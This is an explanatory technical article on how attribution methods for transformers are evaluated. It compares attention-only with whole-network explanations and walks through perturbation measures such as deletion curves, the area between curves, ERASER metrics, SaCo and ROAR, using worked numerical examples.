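# Evaluating attribution methods for transformers: perturbation tests and the comparison of attention-only with whole-network explanations

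## Attribution and the parts of a transformer

An attribution method scores each part of a neural network's input by how much it contributed to one of the network's outputs. Researchers use these methods on networks they cannot understand by inspection, often to check whether a network relies on something it should not. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, mention an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark on the photographs. The uses have since widened. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) lists work that uses attributions to correct faults in vision models and to steer the text that language models generate, so a wrong attribution can now lead to a faulty correction as well as a misleading explanation.

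The transformer is the architecture behind current language models and many image classifiers. It computes attention weights, which are numbers that set how much each part of the input feeds into each other part. These weights look like an explanation of the output, and some attribution methods use only them. Other methods trace the output back through every operation in the network. The two approaches can highlight different words or image regions for the same prediction, and nobody knows the right answer in advance. Researchers therefore evaluate the methods indirectly, often by deleting parts of the input in the order a method ranks them and recording how the output changes.

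### What an attribution is

If a sentiment classifier labels the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" positive, an attribution for that label is a list of nine numbers, one per word. We would expect a large positive number for "superb", a negative one for "thin" and something near zero for "the". Transformers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so in practice the list has one number per token.

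Attribution works the same way for images. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches 16 pixels wide, yields 196 tokens, and their scores make a coarse heatmap over the picture. If the photograph shows both a monkey and a spoon, an example from *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), the map for each class should concentrate on the matching object. A method that produces the same map for both classes is class-agnostic.

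In symbols, let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the input tokens and $f_c(x)$ the network's score for class $c$, usually the raw score before its conversion into a probability. An attribution is a vector $R = (R_1, \dots, R_n)$, where $R_i$ is the contribution of token $i$ to $f_c(x)$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add a baseline $x'$ to the definition: an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or a row of zero vectors. Many methods then aim for scores that add up to the difference the input makes,

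$$\sum_i R_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x').$$

The choice of baseline is easy to overlook, but it can change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). A standard method gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ credit of ½ each when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives all the credit to $x_2$ when the baseline is (1, 0), since only $x_2$ has changed. Each attribution is correct for its baseline.

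### Inside a transformer block

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer is a stack of blocks with the same layout. Each token enters a block as a vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers and leaves as another vector of the same size. Each block has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which works on each token separately.

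Attention begins with three learned matrices, which turn the vector $u_i$ entering the sublayer into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q u_i, \qquad k_i = W_K u_i, \qquad v_i = W_V u_i.$$

The query of token $i$ meets the key of every token $j$ in a dot product, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}.$$

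Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the dot products from growing so large that the softmax has almost no gradient. The weights in row $i$ are positive and sum to one, so $A_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$'s value vector in the average used to update token $i$. In ViT and in text classifiers such as BERT, every token can attend to every other token. Language models that generate text set the weights on later tokens to zero.

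The block runs this computation several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own matrices. With $h$ numbering the heads and $W_O^h$ the part of the output matrix that belongs to head $h$, the result for token $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i(u) = \sum_h \sum_j A_{ij}^h \, W_O^h v_j^h.$$

Token $j$ therefore contributes its attention weight times the vector $W_O v_j$ through one head, so a token with a large weight may contribute little if its vector is short. Suppose token $i$ attends to a comma with weight 0.8 and to "superb" with weight 0.2, and their vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2. The comma then adds a vector of length 0.08 and "superb" adds one of length 0.4, so ranking the two tokens by attention weight alone would reverse their order.

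The block then adds the attention result to the incoming vector through the residual path, giving $x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i$. The sum therefore contains the token's earlier content as well as what attention brings from other tokens.

Normalisation rescales each token's vector. The usual form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's own entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

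$$\mathrm{LN}(u) = \gamma \odot \frac{u - \mu(u)}{\sigma(u)} + \beta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

The MLP, finally, is a small two-layer network,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(u) = W_2\, \phi(W_1 u + b_1) + b_2,$$

with a nonlinear function $\phi$ between its two matrices (ReLU in the original, GELU in ViT). It has a residual path of its own.

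Designs differ in where the normalisation sits. ViT normalises before each sublayer, so that with $x$, $y$ and $z$ for the tokens before, halfway through and after the block,

$$y = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad z = y + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(y)).$$

The original transformer and BERT normalise after each residual addition, an arrangement that *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) labels Post-LN:

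$$y = \mathrm{LN}(x + \mathrm{Attn}(x)), \qquad z = \mathrm{LN}(y + \mathrm{MLP}(y)).$$

The difference matters for attribution because the residual path runs uninterrupted from input to output in the first design but passes through a normalisation at every step in the second. A classifier of either kind usually has one extra token, the classification token, and computes $f_c$ from that token's vector after the last block. Many explanations of a classification therefore describe how information from the other tokens reached this one.

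The dimensions give a rough idea of how much of the block lies outside the attention weights. In the original model, with $d = 512$, eight heads and an inner MLP width of 2048, one encoder block has about 3.1 million weights, excluding biases and normalisation parameters. Two thirds of these are in the MLP. One sixth are in the query and key matrices, the only matrices in the block used to compute $A$ from the sublayer's input. The proportions are the same in the base-size ViT. The number of weights in a component does not measure its importance to a prediction, and only experiments can show which omissions damage an explanation.

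### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of explanations that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. A heatmap can therefore be plausible to a reader without being faithful to the model.

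An attribution can convince readers without being faithful to the model. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews largely ignore a review's text when it contains an explicit rating such as "7 / 10". If such a classifier labels one of these reviews positive, an attribution that highlights "superb" and "moving" would satisfy almost any reader, but it would be false. A developer needs the attribution that highlights "7 / 10", which would look like a malfunction but correctly show what the classifier had learned. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example, in which a judge consults a model's prediction of reoffending together with an explanation of it. An explanation that convinces the judge without being faithful may be the worst outcome.

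Asking people whether an explanation looks good therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is mistaken. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had used.

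Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simplifies and some input will always expose the simplification. Recent work, such as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), still adopts both the distinction and the graded reading. Heatmaps that give each token one score also assume that tokens contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind much of the literature but do not endorse it. It fails for a phrase like "not bad", where each word's contribution depends on the other.

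### Methods that work on any network

Several attribution methods need no knowledge of the transformer's design and serve as baselines for those that do. They differ greatly in how much computation they need. A forward pass computes the output from the input, and a backward pass computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input value.

Leave-one-out removes a single token and records the change, $R_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ without } i)$. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) uses a version that replaces each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measures the effect on the probability of the correct class. Leave-one-out takes $n + 1$ forward passes for $n$ tokens. Occlusion applies the same idea to images by covering one patch at a time, typically with grey. It needs one forward pass per position plus one for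 the intact image.

Input×Gradient multiplies each token's vector by the gradient of the score with respect to it, $R_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x)$, which requires one forward and one backward pass. A part of the input scores highly only if it is present and the output is sensitive to it. However, a gradient describes the function only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so Input×Gradient assigns $x$ a score of zero, although setting $x$ to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

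Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, $x$ now receives the full credit of 1, and in general the scores add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$. The method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations, each a forward and a backward pass. Gradients in deep networks fluctuate sharply between inputs that look identical, so SmoothGrad also averages gradients, using copies of the input with added random noise. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass.

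KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. A token's Shapley value is the change in output when it is added to the tokens already present, averaged over every order in which the tokens could be added. Exact calculation requires $2^n$ evaluations for $n$ features, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP instead samples subsets of tokens and fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients are the scores. With a single baseline, each sampled subset requires one forward pass.

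These definitions can disagree even when calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the minimum of two numbers, evaluated at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output of 1 to the first number, because it alone limits the result. Shapley values give each number ½. Leave-one-out gives each number 1, since removing either reduces the minimum to zero. Attribution methods also disagree on real models. When Bastings and colleagues ran four common methods on one BERT prediction, the word "eastwood" ranked first under one method, last under two and in the middle under the fourth.

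### Three families of methods for transformers

Methods designed for transformers differ chiefly in how much of the block they use.

| Family | What it takes from the block | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-only | The weights $A$, sometimes with a fixed allowance for the residual path | Value vectors, output matrix, normalisation, MLP, the class being explained |
| Gradient-weighted attention | The weights $A$, multiplied by gradients or relevance from the class score | Everything outside $A$, except as it affects the multipliers |
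| Whole-network | Attention, values, residual paths, normalisation and MLP | No component, though some versions treat $A$ and $\sigma$ as constants |

Abnar and Zuidema's rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, is the best-known attention-only method other than raw attention. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) retains rollout, arguing that the attention matrices are part of the forward computation and so closer to it than a gradient calculated afterwards. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) disagree in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, calling it "myopic" to reduce an attention head to its scores when the head also computes values and the network contains other layers.

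Their own method shows that these categories overlap. It carries relevance backwards through the whole network, uses that relevance, with gradients, to weight the attention maps, and takes the final scores from the maps. Judged by the source of its final scores, it belongs with gradient-weighted attention, but *Learning to Explain* (2026) classifies it as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score back layer by layer and is the technique behind most whole-network methods for transformers. Whole-network methods also differ in how they treat attention. According to *Playing the Network Backward*, some hold the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed and follow only the value vectors through attention, while others pass relevance through the softmax as well. When $A$ is fixed, a token gets credit for the content it supplied but not for its influence on the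 attention weights.

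## How a perturbation test scores an explanation

A perturbation test scores an attribution by deleting parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. If the attribution has found the parts that the output depends on, deleting them should change the output quickly, and deleting other parts should have little effect.

For a single input, the procedure has four steps.

1. Compute the attribution for a class $c$ and sort the input parts (words, tokens, pixels or patches) from the highest score to the lowest.
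2. Remove the part at the top of the list. In practice this usually means overwriting it, for example with grey, with zeros or with a marker for an unknown word.
3. Run the network on what remains, record the output and go back to step 2 until no parts are left.
4. Average the recorded outputs. Then repeat the procedure on many inputs and average again.

Bach and colleagues introduced the idea as pixel-flipping in 2015, in the same paper as LRP. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) applied it to regions of an image and added a second run in reverse order, from lowest score to highest. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021) write the original version as a loop of a few lines and judge an explanation more faithful the faster the resulting curve falls.

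Let $x^{(k)}_{\text{most}}$ be the input after removal of the $k$ highest-scoring parts, and $x^{(k)}_{\text{least}}$ the input after removal of the $k$ lowest-scoring parts. The mean heights of the two curves are

$$M = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f_c\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{most}}\big), \qquad L = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f_c\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{least}}\big).$$

A good attribution has a low $M$, because the output collapses early, and a high $L$, because the output holds up until the end. The area between the curves combines them:

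$$\Delta = L - M.$$

A higher score is better. The 2015 paper contained this measure, but later work mostly ignored it until Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) revived it as the "symmetric relevance gain" in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*.

### An example with four words

In a simple example, a sentiment classifier's score is the sum of word effects. "Great" adds 6, "acting" adds 3, "the" adds 1 and "slow" subtracts 2, so the full score is 8 and the score with no words is 0. An attribution that reports these exact effects ranks the words in the order "great", "acting", "the", "slow".

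Removing them in that order takes the score from 8 to 2, then to −1, −2 and finally 0. The mean of these five scores is 1.4. Removing them in the opposite order, starting with "slow", raises the score from 8 to 10, then lowers it to 9, 6 and 0, for a mean of 6.6. The area between the curves is 5.2, the largest possible for any ranking of these words. The table includes two other rankings.

| Ranking | Most-relevant-first curve | Mean | Least-relevant-first curve | Mean | Gap |
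|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By signed effect: great, acting, the, slow | 8, 2, −1, −2, 0 | 1.4 | 8, 10, 9, 6, 0 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| By absolute size: great, acting, slow, the | 8, 2, −1, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 8, 7, 9, 6, 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| A poor ranking: the, acting, slow, great | 8, 7, 4, 6, 0 | 5.0 | 8, 2, 4, 1, 0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |

A short calculation explains the differences. The word in position $p$ of the ranking stays in the input for $p$ of the recorded outputs in the most-relevant-first run and for $n + 1 - p$ of them in the other run. When effects add up, the gap is therefore

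$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{p=1}^{n} (n + 1 - 2p)\, e_p,$$

where $e_p$ is the true effect of the word in position $p$. With four words the multipliers are 3, 1, −1 and −3. The signed ranking gives (18 + 3 − 1 + 6) / 5 = 5.2. "Slow" contributes 6 of those 26 points because a negative effect meets a negative multiplier in last place.

Attention, like any method without negative scores, is at a disadvantage here because it cannot mark "slow" as evidence against the positive label. A model may well attend strongly to "slow", since the word matters to its prediction. Ranking by absolute size places "slow" third and lowers the gap by 1.2 points. If attention ranked it second, behind "great", the gap would fall to 2.0. If attention ranked it first, the gap would fall to −1.2, even with the other three words in the right order.

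A method loses points when it ranks opposing evidence above supporting evidence, and it can avoid this without using negative values. A method that sets every negative contribution to zero would score the words 6, 3, 1 and 0 and still get the full 5.2. The zeros cause a problem only when several words oppose the label, because those words then tie and their order becomes arbitrary.

A random ranking has an average gap of zero, even when effects are not additive. Reversing a ranking swaps its two curves, which flips the sign of the gap. A random shuffle is as likely to produce a ranking as its reverse, so the positive and negative gaps cancel on average, whatever the network computes. On a single sentence, however, a lucky shuffle can beat a reasonable attribution, because the gap has a standard deviation of about 3.0 over the 24 possible orders of these four words. With 3,600 sentences of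 this kind, the standard error of a random ranking's average falls to 0.05, so a dataset of a few thousand inputs can separate methods that a handful of examples could not.

### Why the test needs both directions

In the table, the two means for each ranking add up to 8, the full score. This always happens when effects are additive and the empty input scores zero. Both directions then give the same information, and running both only doubles the gap to the random baseline. Real networks are not additive, so either direction can reveal errors that the other misses.

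Suppose a review contains "superb", "moving" and "the", and the network outputs 5 if "superb" or "moving" is present and 0 otherwise. A sensible attribution ranks "superb" first, "moving" second and "the" last, while a flawed one ranks "the" above "moving". If the most relevant words are removed first, the mean output is 2.5 for the sensible ranking and 3.75 for the flawed one. If the least relevant are removed first, it is 3.75 for both, because "superb" stays in the input until the last step and keeps the output at 5.

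In a second example, the network outputs 5 only when "not" and "bad" are both present, and 0 otherwise. Removing the most relevant words first gives a mean output of 1.25 for both the correct ranking (not, bad, the) and the flawed one (not, the, bad), because removing "not" reduces the output to 0 and later removals can't change it. Removing the least relevant words first gives 2.5 for the correct ranking and 1.25 for the flawed one. Redundant evidence is therefore easier to test by removing the most relevant words first, and jointly necessary evidence by removing the least relevant first. The area between the curves for the two removal orders shows the error in both examples.

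Blücher and colleagues give another reason for combining the two directions. Let $B$ be the mean height of the curve when parts are removed in random order. A method improves on chance by $B - M$ when the most relevant parts go first and by $L - B$ when the least relevant go first. These improvements add up to $L - M$, because $B$ cancels. If the recorded output is a probability, $B - M$ cannot exceed $B$ and $L - B$ cannot exceed $1 - B$. When a network's confidence collapses after a few random deletions, giving a $B$ of 0.1, a good method can therefore improve on chance by at most 0.1 if the most relevant parts go first, but by up to 0.9 if the least relevant go first. The reverse is true for a network that tolerates random deletions.

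Their experiments on 100 ImageNet photographs support this. They ranked several attribution methods under 40 versions of the test, which varied the number of image regions, the content that replaced removed regions, and which of two convolutional classifiers was used. The spread between methods rose with $B$ when the most relevant regions were removed first (correlation 0.88) and fell with $B$ when the least relevant were removed first (−0.92). Across the 40 versions, the most-relevant-first test produced 17 different rankings of the methods and the least-relevant-first test produced 23. In one pair of tests with identical replacement content, Integrated Gradients came first of three methods in one direction and last in the other. Someone promoting a particular method could therefore have picked a version that favoured it.

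Using the area between the curves reduced the number of rankings to seven, and these differed mostly in the order of weak methods or by swaps between neighbouring methods. Scores also varied less across the 40 versions. The variance of LRP's score was 0.011 and 0.013 in the two one-sided tests, compared with 0.0005 for the area between the curves. These results come from convolutional networks, but the algebra that removes $B$ holds for any model.

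According to *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, the combined measure, the area between the curves, depends on the attribution, the quality of the class score being explained, and how cleanly the removal step erases local information. A score of 5.2 on one network and 4.0 on another therefore does not show that the first network's explanation is better. Scores can be compared fairly only between methods that explain the same outputs of the same network under the same removal procedure.

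### Variants and their directions

Papers on transformers use many names for the same basic test, and some report scores where lower is better. Chefer and colleagues call removing the most relevant pixels first *positive perturbation* and removing the least relevant first *negative perturbation*. They mask pixels in the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and record top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is correct. They report the area under the accuracy curve (AUC) between 10% and 90% of pixels masked. A good method has a low positive AUC and a high negative AUC. A vision transformer's map has only one score per patch, so they interpolate it to the size of the image before masking. As a result, a mask can cut through a patch and leave part of it visible.

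A tester can also start from an empty input and restore the parts. Image studies often call this *insertion*, and they call most-relevant-first removal *deletion*. The text version is the *activation* test. Every word starts as an unknown-word marker, and the tester restores the original words from the highest attribution score to the lowest. The test reports the area under the activation curve (AUAC), usually measured on the probability of the correct class, and a higher area is better. When the four words are restored in the order of the signed ranking, the score goes from 0 to 6, 9, 10 and then 8.

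Those are exactly the numbers of the least-relevant-first curve in reverse, because restoring the top two words produces the same input as removing the bottom two. Insertion therefore adds no information if the tester has already run the least-relevant-first test with the same replacement. The two tests are not equivalent if they use different replacements, such as grey for deletion and a blurred copy of the picture for insertion.

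The *pruning* test asks a different question. It removes words in order of absolute score, smallest first, and records how far the raw output has moved from its original value in either direction:

$$\text{AU-MSE} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\big(f_c(x) - f_c(x^{(k)}_{\text{small}})\big)^2.$$

Here $x^{(k)}_{\text{small}}$ lacks the $k$ parts whose scores are closest to zero, and the name stands for the area under the mean squared error, where lower is better. A rise in the output increases the squared error but improves the result on the least-relevant-first curve. For the four words, the absolute ranking gives squared errors of 0, 1, 1, 4 and 64, with a mean of 14.0. Removing the words by signed score instead, "slow" first, gives 0, 4, 1, 4 and 64, with a mean of 14.6. The absolute ranking is therefore better on this measure, although it is worse on the area between the curves. Both results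 are correct, because the area between the curves measures support for a class, while the squared error measures any influence on the output.

ERASER, a 2019 benchmark for text by DeYoung and colleagues, defines a pair of measures that need no complete curve. If $r$ is the set of highest-scoring tokens, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_c(x) - f_c(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f_c(x) - f_c(r),$$

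where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those tokens, $r$ alone is the text reduced to them, and $f_c$ is normally a probability. Comprehensiveness should be high, since the text without its important words should no longer support the prediction. Sufficiency should be low despite its name, because it measures what the prediction loses when only the important words remain. For scores that cover every token, the benchmark averages each measure over several sizes of $r$.

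If $r$ is "great" and "acting", the comprehensiveness in the example is 8 − (−1) = 9. The sufficiency is 8 − 9 = −1, which is negative because leaving out "slow" raises the score.

ERASER also includes excerpts that people marked as the reasons for a label. Chefer and colleagues use only the benchmark's token-F1 score, which measures an explanation's overlap with those excerpts. That score measures plausibility, so it does not belong with the perturbation measures even when a results table lists them together.

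| Measure | What the tester does | Better | Four words, raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive perturbation AUC, deletion | Removes parts from the highest score down | Lower | 1.4 |
| Negative perturbation AUC | Removes parts from the lowest score up | Higher | 6.6 |
| Area between the curves | Runs both and subtracts | Higher | 5.2 |
| Insertion, AUAC | Restores parts from the highest score down | Higher | 6.6 |
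| AU-MSE | Removes parts from the smallest absolute score up | Lower | 14.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | Removes the top parts (here two) | Higher | 9 |
| Sufficiency | Keeps only the top parts (here two) | Lower | −1 |

The newest applications extend this procedure to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) treat each step as a unit and ask which earlier units a later one depends on. They remove up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the top-ranked, and record how far the log probability of the later unit drops. The removal order is the same as in positive perturbation, but a larger area is better because they plot the drop instead of the remaining output.

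### Choices that change the score

Even with the same measure, the choice of which output to record can reverse a comparison. For example, two imperfect rankings of the four words are "great, the, slow, acting" and "acting, the, great, slow". On the raw score, the first wins with a gap of 2.4 to the second's 2.0. If the tester converts each score $f$ into the probability of a positive label, $1/(1+e^{-f})$, the gaps become 0.09 and 0.17, and the second wins.

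This happens because the probability saturates at high scores. Scores of 6 and 10 both give probabilities above 0.99, so changes among high scores barely affect the probability. It changes much more when the score crosses zero, and the second ranking lowers the score to −2. Saturation also makes signed and absolute ranking harder to distinguish. Their least-relevant-first means are 6.6 and 6.0 for the raw score, but both are 0.899 for the probability.

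Accuracy discards still more detail, because it changes only when the predicted class changes. If the classifier labels a review positive whenever the score is above zero, the poor ranking from the first table leaves the prediction positive in both directions until no words remain. The ranking's gap in accuracy is therefore zero, although its gap in raw score is −2.0. Averaging over thousands of inputs recovers part of this information, since their margins differ. Accuracy is also easy to interpret, but it still gives most weight to the removals that push an input across a decision boundary.

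The tester must also choose which class to explain. Chefer and colleagues run their test with maps for the predicted class and again with maps for the true class. The two maps differ only for images that the network misclassifies. If it mistakes a dog for a wolf, a faithful map for "wolf" marks the evidence behind the mistake, and removing that evidence may correct the prediction. Accuracy would then rise during a most-relevant-first run, which counts against the map. Chefer and colleagues therefore expect methods that can explain a chosen class to do better with the true class. A class-agnostic method produces the same map for both classes, so its score stays the same.

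Sometimes the tester chooses whether to rank by signed or absolute score, and sometimes the attribution method determines it. Absolute ranking does worse in the four-word example because the signs there are correct. Blücher and colleagues found the opposite for Input×Gradient on a convolutional network. Its area between the curves was 0.05 with signed scores and 0.19 with absolute ones, on a scale where a random ranking scores zero. For Integrated Gradients, the same change made almost no difference (0.23 and 0.24). A likely explanation is that Input×Gradient often finds the influential regions but gets the direction of their influence wrong. A low score may therefore reflect unreliable signs rather than a failure to locate the evidence, and distinguishing the two requires testing both rankings.

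The size of the removed unit also affects the result. If the tester removes "the acting" as one phrase with an effect of 4, the best possible gap for the sentence falls from 5.2 to 4.0, and the test can no longer detect whether a method ranked "the" above "acting". Blücher and colleagues' 40 versions of the test used between 25 and 5,000 regions per image. The number of regions predicted how far a ranking departed from the most common one at least as well as the replacement content did, and better than the choice of network did. Larger units can also hide opposing effects. Removing "acting" and "slow" together changes the score by only 1, although removing either word alone changes it by more.

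Testers tend to remove many patches at a time to reduce computation. For one attribution method, removing the 196 patches of an image one at a time takes 392 forward passes across both directions, or almost 20 million for the ImageNet validation set. Masking in steps of ten percentage points from 10% to 90% takes 18 passes per image, or 900,000 in all.

Finally, papers average over different ranges. For the signed ranking of the four words, the gaps between the curves total 26 points. Dividing by the five recorded outputs gives 5.2. Blücher and colleagues divide by the number of parts, which would give 6.5, and an average that leaves out the intact and empty inputs would give 8.7. These choices change only the scale, so the methods keep the same order on this sentence.

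Stopping a perturbation test early can change how the methods rank. When Samek and colleagues plotted deletion curves for two convolutional classifiers, the curve for Integrated Gradients fell fastest at first and then stagnated, while those for occlusion and LRP declined steadily. Integrated Gradients would compare better with the other two on an average over the first 10% of removals than on an average over the whole curve.

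### What the order of the scores leaves out

All of the curve-based measures use an attribution only to sort the input, so any scores that give the same order get the same result. The gap is 5.2 whether the scores for the four words are 6, 3, 1 and −2; 100, 3, 1 and −2; or 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. But a reader would draw very different conclusions from these three lists. According to the last, all four words support the positive label about equally, which is false for "slow" and misleading for "great".

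Wei and colleagues use language models as some of their baselines, asking them to name the important reasoning steps. Because the evaluation depends only on the ranking, they request a ranked list of step labels without scores. The results can appear in the same table as those of methods that calculate a score for every step.

Perturbation tests use only the order of the scores, which is a limitation for transformers because many methods produce scores whose sizes are also meant to be informative. Whole-network methods often aim for scores that add up to the output, and readers compare the shades in a heatmap. Multiplying every score by ten, or moving the largest scores closer together without changing their order, would change both the sum and the heatmap but not the test result.

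Several measures also take the size of the scores into account. Sensitivity-n, which Blücher and colleagues mention, removes a fixed number of parts and compares the sum of their scores with the actual drop in the output. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* proposes Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which measures how well both the order and the size of the scores match the model's response. In the paper's experiments, this measure was four times as sensitive to changes in the attribution as existing metrics and twice as consistent.

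SaCo, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, is a measure that Wu and colleagues designed for vision transformers in 2024. The tester sorts the pixels by score and divides them into groups of equal size. Each group $i$ has a total score $s_i$. The tester then removes each group separately from the otherwise intact image and records the drop $d_i$ in the probability of the predicted class. For every pair of groups with $s_i \geq s_j$, the group with the higher score should cause at least as large a drop. The coefficient is

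$$\text{SaCo} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} t_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}, \qquad t_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } d_i \geq d_j, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with the groups numbered from the highest score to the lowest. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. A pair in the wrong order costs more when the attribution places the two groups far apart.

The same calculation works on the four words if each word forms its own group and the raw score replaces the probability. Suppose two attributions both rank the words in the order "great", "acting", "slow", "the". One assigns them 6, 3, 2 and 1, and the other assigns them 6, 5.5, 5 and 0. The area between the curves is 4.0 for both. Both also put only one pair in the wrong order, ranking "slow" above "the" although removing "slow" raises the score. The first attribution separates this pair by 1 point, out of a total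 of 16 across all pairs, and gets a coefficient of 0.88. The second separates it by 5 points out of 18.5 and gets 0.46.

However, SaCo uses the sizes only to weight mistakes in the order. An attribution with every pair in the right order scores 1 however distorted its numbers are, so the lists that began with 100 and 0.28 would both score 1. Because SaCo removes each group separately, it can also miss effects that cumulative removal can reveal. In the review where either "superb" or "moving" is enough, no single deletion changes the output, so all the drops are equal. SaCo counts equal drops as agreement, so even a ranking with "the" at the top gets a perfect coefficient.

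## When removing input makes the test unreliable

In a perturbation test, the tester removes part of the input and, if the output falls, concludes that the prediction depended on that part. This conclusion is reliable only under four conditions. The model must still be able to make meaningful predictions on the altered input, and whatever replaces the removed part must be neutral. The test must remove the same amount of input for every method it compares. If the output does not fall, the model must still be producing it by the same computation. Researchers have found failures of all four conditions, some serious enough for a random ranking to score better than a real explanation.

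### Inputs unlike the training data

An image classifier learns from intact photographs, so its training doesn't establish how it should respond to a photograph full of grey holes. Such an input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. If the output falls, the network may have lost the evidence it was using, or it may be failing because the picture is strange. Outputs on strange inputs can also be misleadingly high. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) mentions a digit classifier that can assign 91% confidence to pure noise.

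Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the fall in accuracy occurs because the altered images are unfamiliar to the network. Their convolutional classifier, ResNet-50, scored 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, recovering 63 of the 76 points lost. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the images.

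The unfamiliarity of masked inputs lowers some methods' curves more than others', which biases comparisons between them. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) compared random masking with Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse heatmaps from a late convolutional layer. Early in the test, masking random pixels lowered the class score faster than masking the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Grad-CAM's top pixels form a compact area, whereas random pixels are isolated, and isolated holes seem to do extra damage. To separate the effect of isolation from that of pixel importance, Wang and Wang masked a random selection of Grad-CAM's top pixels. The score then fell faster than under either Grad-CAM's own order or fully random masking. A method that produces speckled maps can therefore gain an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

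### Retraining on damaged inputs

Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) as a remedy. The tester computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels, a fixed share of each image, with the mean colour, trains the same architecture from scratch and measures its accuracy. The new network was trained on images altered in the same way, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information.

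An artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, shows the benefit of retraining. The researchers deliberately ranked the 12 useless features first. When features were removed in that order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until the informative features began to be removed. When ROAR was applied to photographs, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking.

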